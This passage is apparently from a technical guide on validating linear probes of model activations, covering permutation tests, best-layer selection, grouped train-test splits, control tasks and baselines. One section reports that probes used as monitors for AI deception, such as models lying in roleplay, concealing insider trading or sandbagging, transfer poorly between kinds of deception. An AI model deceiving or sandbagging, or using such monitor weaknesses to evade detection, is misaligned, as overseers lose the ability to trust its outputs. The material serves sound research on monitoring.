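Large errors in accuracy estimates also let researchers find good scores by trying different methods. Varoquaux demonstrated this with brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, which Haxby and colleagues published in 2001. He swapped the two labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%, and ran almost 50 analyses that combined two kinds of classifier with different amounts of voxel selection and smoothing. Each analysis was a standard choice that a reviewer would be unlikely to question. With all 12 sessions,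 the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best analysis reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%.

Varoquaux also found that published accuracy tends to fall as sample size rises. Selective publication could produce this pattern, as it could in the autism studies that Vabalas and colleagues surveyed. But larger studies also tend to include more varied patients and scanners, which could make the task harder. Varoquaux notes that few studies have tested this explanation. One that did found that pooling scans from many sites improved the prediction of autism.

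Other evidence favours the second explanation. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier autism classifiers lost considerable accuracy when researchers moved from one site to several. It also cites Schnack and Kahn, who attribute the higher accuracy of small studies to their more uniform samples. Both explanations could apply to probes, since 200 sentences from one template are more uniform than 20,000 statements on all subjects. A researcher with a large dataset can tell the two explanations apart by drawing random subsets of different sizes, which changes the sample size but not the population.

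### Scores of 70% from noise

In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) warned brain researchers against comparing a score directly with 50%. They generated 100 datasets of Gaussian noise, assigned the samples to two classes at random, and ran tenfold cross-validation on 24 to 500 samples. With small samples, some scores reached 70% or more. Changing the number of folds or repeating the cross-validation 20 times made almost no difference. Brain recordings from before any stimulus, when there was nothing to decode, gave similar results.

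Their remedy is a table of binomial thresholds. To be significant at the 5% level, a score must exceed 62.5% with 40 samples, 58% with 100, 56% with 200 and 53.6% with 500. With 40 samples, at least 26 must be correct, because 25 or more would be correct by chance 7.7% of the time.

Vabalas and colleagues disputed the claim that small samples push accuracy above chance. They attributed the excess to the validation method, because nested cross-validation stayed at chance in their simulations. They are right about average accuracy, but individual scores can reach 70% without any flaw in the validation. An unbiased test on 24 noise samples gives 17 or more correct answers (at least 70.8%) about 3% of the time. Combrisson and Jerbi also describe no feature selection, and their noise scores scatter about evenly around 50%, as expected from chance alone.

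The binomial thresholds are too lenient for cross-validated scores. The training sets of different folds overlap, so their errors are correlated, and the total number of errors varies more than it would if they were independent. Combrisson and Jerbi acknowledge this limitation, which matters most below about 100 samples. *MVPA 7*, a set of training slides on brain decoding from the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommends a binomial test for a single test set and a permutation test for cross-validation.

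### The best of 32 layers

A guessing probe gets at least 26 of 40 test statements right with a probability of only 0.04, so a score of 65% would normally count as significant. But a researcher who fits a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best one has had 32 chances. If the layers' scores were independent, the probability that at least one reached 26 would be

$$1-(1-0.0403)^{32}\approx 0.73$$

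To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the best layer would have to get 30 of the 40 right, or 75%.

In a real model, the probes' results are correlated, because each layer adds a limited change to the previous layer's output and all the probes use the same statements and labels. Neighbouring probes therefore tend to be right by chance on the same statements. If all 32 probes gave identical answers, the probability would be 4% again, and if they behaved like eight independent probes, it would be 28%. The researcher usually doesn't know how strong this correlation is, so no simple formula gives the right threshold.

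Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy can inflate the reported score. One solution is to choose the layer without the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing 32 layers with cross-validation on the training set alone. The other solution is to measure how high the best layer scores when the labels are unrelated to the activations.

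### The permutation test

A permutation test answers that question by repeating the analysis with shuffled labels. For a probe that the researcher picks from 32 layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels, and record the best layer's held-out score, $T$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the statements, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Rerun everything that used the labels, including feature selection, the choice of penalty and the fitting of the probe, at all 32 layers with this one shuffle.
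4. Record the highest of the 32 scores, $T_b$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $B$ shuffled scores, and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

If 30 of 999 shuffles score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.031. The 1 added to the numerator counts the real labelling, which would be another random labelling if there were nothing to find. It also keeps the p-value from being zero. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses 200 shuffles to test a direction chosen from 29 layers. No shuffle matched the real score, so the paper reports the smallest possible p-value, 1/201, or about 0.005.

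All layers must use the same shuffle, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) specifies for comparisons between models. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy the correlation between layers, so the best shuffled score would typically be too high and the test would miss real effects.

Correcting for the choice of the best layer can make a large difference. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) probed four language models for their familiarity with named entities and chose the best layer again in each of 1,000 label shuffles. That layer's AUROC averaged about 0.65 with shuffled labels, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level was between 0.721 and 0.742, depending on the model. The thresholds are this high partly because the study counts an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, since a reversed ranking separates the classes equally well. The study also gives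 bootstrap intervals for the best layer, and notes that they are slightly optimistic because they don't account for how that layer was chosen.

Choices other than the layer also need to be repeated in each shuffle. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) takes the maximum over 1,089 candidate locations in each shuffle. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) repeats the choice of penalty in each of its 1,000 shuffles whenever the original analysis chose one.

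The shuffle should also preserve any structure in the data that is unrelated to the question. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses pairs of true and false statements on the same topic, so it swaps labels only within pairs. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes for binding pockets in proteins, shuffles labels only within each protein. Shuffling across proteins would change the number of pocket labels in each protein, which would make the threshold too low.

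The same paper tests claims about where in a network information first appears. It requires the probe to beat its threshold at five adjacent layers. If layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, five particular layers would all pass by luck about three times in 10 million. Correlation between layers makes such runs far more common, so the paper counts how often the shuffled scores produce a run of five.

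### Excess separability

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, shows both how to run a permutation test on a language model and how it can go wrong. Braun wanted to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. The method trains a probe at each layer to tell the suspect questions from reference questions that the model has probably not seen. Braun's starting point was the largest gap, over all layers, between the probe's accuracy $A_\ell$ and the accuracy $A_{\text{text}}$ of a classifier that has no access to the model under test:

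$$T=\max_\ell\,(A_\ell-A_{\text{text}})$$

After each shuffle, the researcher recomputes both accuracies and takes the maximum again. Braun avoids refitting thousands of probes by using ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix times the vector of labels. As long as the penalty stays the same, the researcher computes the matrix once per layer and set of folds, and each shuffle takes one multiplication. With 1,000 questions in each set, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for refitting.

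Braun found a problem with $T$ itself by simulating two sets of questions that differed in their surface features but not in whether the model had seen them. The test should have given a false positive about 5% of the time, but the rate rose from 3% to 98.8% as Braun increased the number of features in the text classifier from 96 to 1,200. A classifier with more features has more weights to estimate, so its accuracy fell and the probe's advantage over it grew.

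Braun therefore replaced the maximum with a single comparison of accuracy across depths. Because this comparison was fixed in advance, it needs no correction for the choice of layer. It is a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that sum to zero, so any baseline that is the same at every layer cancels out. Surface differences can also be easier to decode at some depths than at others, so Braun subtracted the same weighted sum for a placebo, a comparison between two groups of reference questions.

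The simulations also showed why the probe needs to be refit after each shuffle. A bootstrap that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of cases, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for the permutation test, which refits the probe.

Braun then tried the method on models with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had deliberately put benchmark questions into the training data. The developers had picked these questions at random, so the remaining questions were an ideal reference set. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075. But Braun had treated the placebo correction as exact in the shuffles, even though it depended on the particular split of the reference questions. Across eight other splits, the correction varied 1.3 times as much as the shuffled scores. Once Braun included this variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

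The result was also doubtful because it came from the model that had seen each question seven times, while the model that had seen each one 50 times gave no significant result. Braun concludes that none of the tests shows contamination. A permutation test accounts only for the sources of random variation that its shuffles reproduce, and these shuffles left out the largest source.

### What shuffling cannot rule out

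A small p-value shows that the activations are related to the labels, but not why. In Braun's simulations, a permutation test on the probe's raw accuracy was significant every time because the two sets of questions differed, although the model had memorised nothing. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the activations, including links that come from wording, length or topic, so the test can't distinguish a concept from a confound.

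*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how much a confound can contribute to a probe's accuracy. It trained probes to recognise prompts that derail a 70-billion-parameter model's response. From layer 16 onward, the probes beat all 200 shuffles, and their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) peaked at 0.866. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model that had not produced the responses. The prompts that led to derailed responses were more ambiguous, and even the small model's activations carried that information. Ambiguity may account for an accuracy above 0.72 in the larger model, whose activations could encode the same prompts in more detail.

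Arbitrary directions can also score well when two sets of texts differ in many ways. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.94 and a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest the test could give. Yet at many layers the probe did no better than directions chosen without regard to the labels.

The shuffled-label test also misses some forms of leakage. If the test set contains near-copies of training statements, a probe can get them right by memorising the training statements. Shuffling each label separately gives many of the copies different labels from their originals, so memorising no longer helps, and the real score beats the shuffled ones because of the leakage. Giving all copies of a statement the same shuffled label lets the shuffled probes benefit from memorising too, which removes the false result.

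A probe can have a low p-value and still perform poorly. On a balanced test set of 36,000 examples, the size Wu and Wei used, the standard error at chance is 0.26 percentage points. An accuracy of 51% would be almost four standard errors above chance, but the probe would still be wrong about nearly half of the examples.

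## Which examples to hold out

A permutation test can show that a probe's score is not luck, but what else the score shows depends on how the test examples differ from the training examples. If all 200 statements have the form "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the researcher splits them at random, the test set contains new cities in the same sentence form. A high score is then evidence that the probe works on other sentences of that form, but it doesn't show whether the probe works on statements about chemistry, statements in French or lies told in conversation, because the test set contained none of these.

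To test a broader claim, the researcher holds out whole groups of examples. Each example gets a group label, such as its topic, and all examples with the same label go on the same side of the train-test split, or into the same fold. The table lists the usual choices for a truth probe.

| Held-out unit | What is new in the test set | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Items from groups the probe has seen | Truth is decodable for more items from the same source |
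| Matched pair | Facts of which the probe has seen neither the true nor the false version | The same claim, with no distortion from near-copies |
| Template | Sentence structure | The probe does not depend on one phrasing |
| Topic | Subject matter | The probe does not depend on the vocabulary of one subject |
| Dataset | Topic, format and the way people made the labels | The probe works on data that someone else collected differently |
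| Language | Vocabulary and grammar | The direction is shared between languages |

A probe can pass one of these tests and fail another. Having few groups also limits the evidence, since a test on three held-out topics gives only three outcomes, however many statements each topic contains. Groups can also overlap. "Chicago is in Canada" is about a city in the United States but names Canada, so a researcher has to remove such statements from the training data to hold out Canada completely.

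The inner folds of nested cross-validation need the same grouping. With random inner folds, the researcher may choose a weak penalty because it helps the probe memorise groups that are absent from the outer test set.

### Near-copies and matched pairs

Suppose a dataset contains 100 facts, each in two paraphrases with the same label, and a probe has learned nothing about truth but gives any near-copy of a training statement the same label as the original. In a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test statements have their paraphrase in the training set. The probe gets all of those right and half of the others, so its accuracy is about 90%. If the researcher puts both paraphrases of each fact in the same set, the probe's accuracy is 50%.

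If the two partners are a true and a false version of the same fact, the probe usually gives each test statement the label of its near-identical partner. That label is always wrong, so the probe's accuracy is about 10%.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used paired training data, in which one version of each example contradicted what the model had memorised and the other did not. With a random split, the held-out accuracy of the probe at layer 8 fell below 50%, to 24%. When the split kept each pair together, the accuracy was 56%.

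The same thing can happen with groups larger than pairs. Marks and Tegmark's "cities" and "neg_cities" datasets each contain 1,500 statements, and LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions. Some logistic probes trained on a random 80% of both datasets scored well below 50% on the rest. Researchers discussing this online traced it to the balance of the data. Suppose there are ten statements about India, five true and five false, and two of them are in the test set. If both are true, the training set has three true and five false statements about India. A probe that has learned only the country will then predict "false" for both test statements and be wrong. If the two have different labels, the training set is balanced and the probe scores 50% on average. The two share a label four times in nine, so the expected accuracy is 28%.

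The very low scores disappeared in a rerun with 10,000 inputs built from randomly generated text. Another proposal was to draw both sets from the full data with replacement, which removes the imbalance but puts copies of some statements in both sets. Splitting by country avoids both problems.

A researcher who sees a score of 24% can tell that something is wrong. The same problem is harder to notice when a probe scores 60% on a random split but would score 75% on a grouped one, because 60% looks like an ordinary weak result.

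### When each class has its own dataset

No split can separate a concept from its source if every class comes from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, using three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They took 250 problems each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from patterns) and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation). A probe on the last input token at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy. But each kind of reasoning came from only one dataset, so the probe could have been recognising the dataset instead.

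They then used ridge regression to predict each activation from the number of answer options, the length of the model's response and the source dataset. After they subtracted these predictions, a new probe scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that task format explains the entire separation.

This conclusion is too strong. Since source and label coincide, subtracting everything the source predicts also removes everything the label predicts, which leaves the three classes with nearly the same mean activation. For balanced classes with equal means, the logistic loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, so a linear probe would fall to about chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal and suggest a version that leaves out the source. They also found that accuracy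 stayed near-perfect on the two datasets with four answer options, so the number of options cannot fully explain it. Steering had no effect beyond that of random directions, but they tested it on at most 15 problems.

Neither the 100% score nor the fall to chance is therefore evidence about whether the model represents kinds of reasoning. A better test would use several datasets for each kind and hold out one dataset per kind. A probe that had only learned to recognise LogiQA would have no basis for labelling an unfamiliar logic dataset deductive.

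*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe for the direction of cause and effect on 160 questions about real-world causes, then tested it on a different benchmark that uses nonsense words for the causes and effects. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.91, so it can't have relied on the names of familiar things.

### Truth probes on new styles and new exams

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways, so a drop in accuracy does not show which difference mattered. Mishra and colleagues separated some of these differences using 500 questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote them as statements in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note and casual internet language. The researchers trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in every style,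 keeping the right and wrong answers to each question in the same set. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC on new textbook statements was 0.775.

| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Exam dataset, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam dataset, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The drop for style is somewhat uncertain, because Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer for each style using that style's test set. The drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 under other rules for choosing the layer. Training on an equal mix of the four styles recovered an average of 0.061 in the three non-textbook styles, so part of the drop came from narrow training data.

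Question format does not explain the large drop on MedMCQA. When 100 MedMCQA questions were rewritten to look like MedQA questions, the AUROC was 0.559, against 0.561 for the originals. The paper suggests that the wrong answers in the two exams may be constructed differently, but does not test this.

On clinical notes, the most distant style, a difference-of-means probe had an average AUROC 0.070 higher than logistic regression. Mishra and colleagues blame the ridge penalty, which they think makes the logistic probe fit textbook prose too closely. But a stronger penalty turns a logistic probe into a difference-of-means probe, so the result suggests that their fixed-strength penalty was too weak. Another likely cause is that logistic regression tilts the probe's direction to cancel interference from other features. The interference may be different in clinical notes, in which case the tilt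 no longer helps and can make the probe less accurate.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* reports the same pattern in a comparison of eight ways of fitting a probe on 18 datasets with Llama-2-13b-chat. The method that corrects the difference of means for the full covariance transferred worst to other datasets, while the best single probe used the plain difference of means. The article divides a probe's accuracy on a new dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. By this measure, 36% of the probes from middle and late layers scored above 80%, and the best averaged 92.8%. The measure overstates how well probes do on hard datasets. If the best probe trained on a dataset is right only 60% of the time, a coin toss, which is right half the time, scores 83%.

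### Deception probes on other kinds of deception

Transfer matters most for monitors, because nobody can collect training examples of every kind of deception in advance. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It released datasets in which the model lies while playing a role, conceals insider trading, or deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging).

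In August 2026, a test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters gave much worse results. Each small model processed responses that the 70B model had generated, and each logistic probe learned to separate honest from deceptive responses in one of the three datasets. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so they tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing the scores would fix this, but knowing to reverse them requires labelled sandbagging examples.

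The gap between these two sets of results does not come from comparing transfer with no transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, list the training data of Apollo's probe as empirical claims, meaning true and false statements about the world. Its high scores on deceptive responses were thus also results on a new kind of data. The two tests differ in at least three other respects:

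- Apollo's probe learned from factual claims, and the small models' probes learned from a single kind of deception, with as few as 171 dialogues.
- Apollo's model is at least seven times as large.
- Apollo's probe read the model that had produced the lies, whereas the small models only read another model's text. A model that reads a lie need not be in the same internal state as one that tells it.

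Size alone is not a convincing explanation. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three other deception datasets in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Within a dataset, every AUROC was at least 0.98. When the probes were tested on the other two datasets, the six AUROCs averaged 0.53 in the smallest model and 0.42 in the largest. Retraining the probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset did not raise the average in the two largest models. One of the training sets resembles Apollo's, with factual questions that the model answered honestly or falsely on instruction. In the 27B model, the probe trained on it scored only 0.46 and 0.15 on the other two datasets. It remains unclear why Apollo's probe did so well, though running all the transfers on the 70B model would help explain it.

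The reversed scores are also only weak evidence that models encode roleplaying and sandbagging in opposite ways. The roleplaying data are free dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the probe may have learned a feature of style that correlates with honesty in the sandbagging data. All five small models were tested on the same texts, so their matching results are not independent. Arbitrary directions can also score far from 0.5. At the last layer in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, 95% of them had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91.

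### Why a transfer fails

A common reply to failed transfers is that the researcher may have estimated the direction badly, and the model could still have one general concept that the probe missed. The concept itself may instead change, so that the model encodes truth or deception along a different direction in the new texts.

A formula shows how the directions determine the score. Let $w_A$ be the probe from the old dataset and $w_B$ the best linear probe for the new one. Assume that both classes in the new dataset are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and that $w_B$ separates their mean scores by $d$ standard deviations. The transferred probe then has

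$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad c=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $c$ is a cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more. If the best probe has an AUROC of 0.98, a transferred probe scores 0.85 when $c=0.5$, 0.50 when $c=0$ and 0.27 when $c=-0.3$. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a related result for a probe trained to distinguish shapes using only red examples. The probe works on blue examples to the extent that the shape direction for blue aligns with the one for red, and it gives reversed answers if the two directions are opposite.

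Ying and colleagues measured a cosine of this kind for pairs of truth and deception datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, using the covariance of all the test activations. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Thousands of directions in which activations hardly vary can dominate the ordinary cosine, so a low value is poor evidence that two probes respond to different things.

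The most useful test is to train a fresh probe on the new dataset and score it on held-out examples from that dataset. If it also fails, despite plenty of labels, the main problem is not that the old probe's direction was badly estimated. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used this design in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements with typos, negation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, then trained and tested probes on the altered versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe's AUROC was at least 0.96 on simple original statements and fell as the model assigned the text lower probability. The activations themselves separated true from false less well on the less probable text.

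The comparison is especially important across languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes in 17 languages to recognise whether a verb agrees with its subject. Accuracy on a new language fell with its grammatical distance from the training language (correlation −0.66 over 272 language pairs). But in four languages, even probes trained on the language itself did no better than chance, so failed transfer to or from those languages is not evidence about whether they share a direction with the others. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) checked for a signal within each language before testing English-trained probes on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin, and concluded that the languages share part of the encoding.

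A fresh probe can also fail because the new inputs contain less information about the label. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. R squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. Garg had generated the data and so could compute the best possible score from the full input. This limit fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe was about as close to the limit as before, so its lower score did not show that the model's representation had got worse. Nobody knows this limit for real text, though human accuracy on the same items gives a rough idea.

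If the fresh probe succeeds where the old one failed, the two directions differ, possibly because of noise. To check, the researcher can train two probes on separate halves of the old dataset. If they disagree with each other as much as with the fresh probe, the old direction is badly estimated, and more labels or a stronger penalty may fix the transfer. If they agree closely, either the concept has changed or the old probe learned a confound. Separate halves are better for this test than cross-validation folds because the folds' training sets overlap. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the five versions of each of its probes. The least similar pair typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 for the probe weights and 0.99 for the difference of means.

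Even a stable direction may not be the general one. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other kinds but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one kind of truth doesn't find it.

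Joint training cannot fully establish that the datasets share a direction. Suppose true and false statements differ only along direction $a$ in one dataset and only along a perpendicular direction $b$ in another. A probe with weights $a+b$ separates both, even though the datasets share no direction. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Leaving one dataset out of the joint training is a stricter test. The probe should still work on that dataset if it has found a direction common to all of them, but there is no reason to expect this if it has only summed the other datasets' directions.

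## Which baseline a probe has to beat

Studies often compare a probe's accuracy with 50%, the score expected from guessing when two classes are equally common. But a probe could exceed 50% by memorising individual words, or because the wording of the texts reveals the label to any classifier, or because even an untrained network preserves enough of its input. Each of these explanations predicts a different score, and a probe's accuracy is evidence against an explanation only if it exceeds the score that explanation predicts.

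| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could luck, or the search over layers and settings, produce this score? |
| Control task | Could the probe get there by memorising a label for each word? |
| Same network with random weights | Does the score depend on anything the network learned in training? |
| The network's own token embeddings | Do the layers make the property easier to read than it was at the input? |
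| Static word vectors | Are fixed associations between words enough? |
| Classifier on the raw text | Could someone predict the label without the model? |

The accuracy of guessing depends on the task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on sequences whose labels change from one position to the next. Guessing from position alone could be correct 50.0% of the time in one task, 24.2% in another and 17.7% in a third. Probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences had almost exactly these accuracies, while probes trained on the real labels scored 93.8% or more.

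A dataset can also be built so that a particular baseline must fail. Suppose it contains statements like "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and each city and each country appears equally often in true and false statements. A linear classifier on averaged word vectors adds up one number per word, so true and false statements get the same average score, and the classifier can do little better than chance. A language model can do better because it combines the city with the country. Averaged word vectors are therefore easy to beat for truth and much harder to beat for place or emotion, where single words reveal a lot. For truth, the probability that a language model assigns to the text is a more demanding baseline.

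### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe finds linguistic structure in a representation or just learns the task itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and chose one of 45 tags for each word.

In their control task, each word keeps one random tag wherever it occurs. If "dog" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, it counts as a past-tense verb in every sentence. The probe has to guess for words that were not in the training data. As a formula, selectivity is

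$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a stronger weight penalty could raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular remedy but did not reliably help.

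The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps the probe on both the linguistic task and the control task.

The 71.2% shows that a linear probe can memorise many words, but not that it did so on the real task, so it doesn't follow that only 26 points of its accuracy come from linguistic structure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on arbitrary tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared by this measure, though the paper's other tests pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe predict random labels. These labels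 depend on word identity, which the activations encode.

A control task is useful only if the training and test sets share something the probe can memorise. If each of 200 statements is about a different city, a probe trained on arbitrary city labels gets about 50% on new cities, so selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 points. Selectivity also does not detect confounds. The probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy could have done so by recognising the datasets, since each kind came from a single dataset. Its selectivity against arbitrary labels for each problem would still have been about 67 points.

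### Information and description length

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between finding structure and learning the task. They measured what a representation $R$ reveals about a label $T$ by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

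Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the activations, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. A network cannot add information about its input, the sentence $S$, so $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the activations, which makes the two quantities equal. The language model BERT therefore trivially contains exactly as much information about syntax as the text does, and so does an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct.

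On this view memorising is not a fault, and the best probe is the most accurate one, because a weaker probe only underestimates the information. Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. They replaced each activation with something that discards the context, such as the static fastText vector for the word, and calculated the gain:

$$I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))$$

where $c(R)$ is the version without context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, a gain of 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of 11 languages, and never by more than 9%. On dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all 11, by at most 12%.

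In theory the gain cannot be negative, but in the other six languages the part-of-speech estimate was at or slightly below zero. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains why such estimates go wrong. The error is the difference between how far each of the two probes falls short of an ideal one, so it is zero only if both fall short equally. The gain can look negative if the probe on BERT needs more data than the probe on fastText. The estimate therefore depends on how easily a probe can extract the information, which the theory does not account for. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

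Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had just proposed a measure that takes ease into account. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first few without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total is

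$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(y_j\mid x_j)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. For 200 true-or-false labels, the first 20 cost 20 bits. If every later probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 180 cost about 27 bits, for a total of 47. Coin-toss labels would cost 200 bits or more. A probe that needs many examples sends more labels at a high price, so the total reflects the whole learning curve and not only its end.

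A large neural network probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.5% accuracy on real parts of speech and 91.9% on control labels, a seemingly modest difference, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for the control labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real labels still took far fewer bits to encode (173 kilobits against 302). A second coding method, which includes the complexity of the probe's weights in the description length, gave similar results. Voita and Titov also found that description length changed much less than accuracy when they varied the size of the probe. The method shares one weakness with selectivity, which is that a label also has a short description if a probe can predict it from an obvious confound.

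### Controls in current studies

These three proposals date from 2019 and 2020, when researchers mostly probed small models for grammar. Control tasks have remained in use. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, presented software that generates them automatically. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still recommend selectivity and treat a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That interpretation is too strong, because a confound can also produce high selectivity.

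Recent studies use controls that test for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will correct its answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the success rate there unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their success.

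Other studies require a probe to beat its baseline by a minimum margin. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a feature of a brain recording as encoded only if the probe's R squared passes a threshold and exceeds its R squared on shuffled and random Gaussian targets by an amount fixed in advance. This prevents a tiny but statistically significant advantage from counting as a discovery.

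### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its outputs still carry information about its input. Each word gets its own random vector, and the average of those vectors over a sentence retains some information about which words occur in it. A linear probe can learn from the training labels that sentences with "awful" tend to be negative. The probe's accuracy then reflects the texts and the probe rather than anything the network learned.

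In 2019, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on an untrained network scored 96.3% at identifying parts of speech, almost as high as a probe on ELMo's second layer. The untrained network still took ELMo's trained word representations as input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turned the comparison into a statistical test by running the same probe on 100 randomised networks and calculating a p-value from their scores.

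| Task | Network | Randomised part | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All weights | Middle layers |
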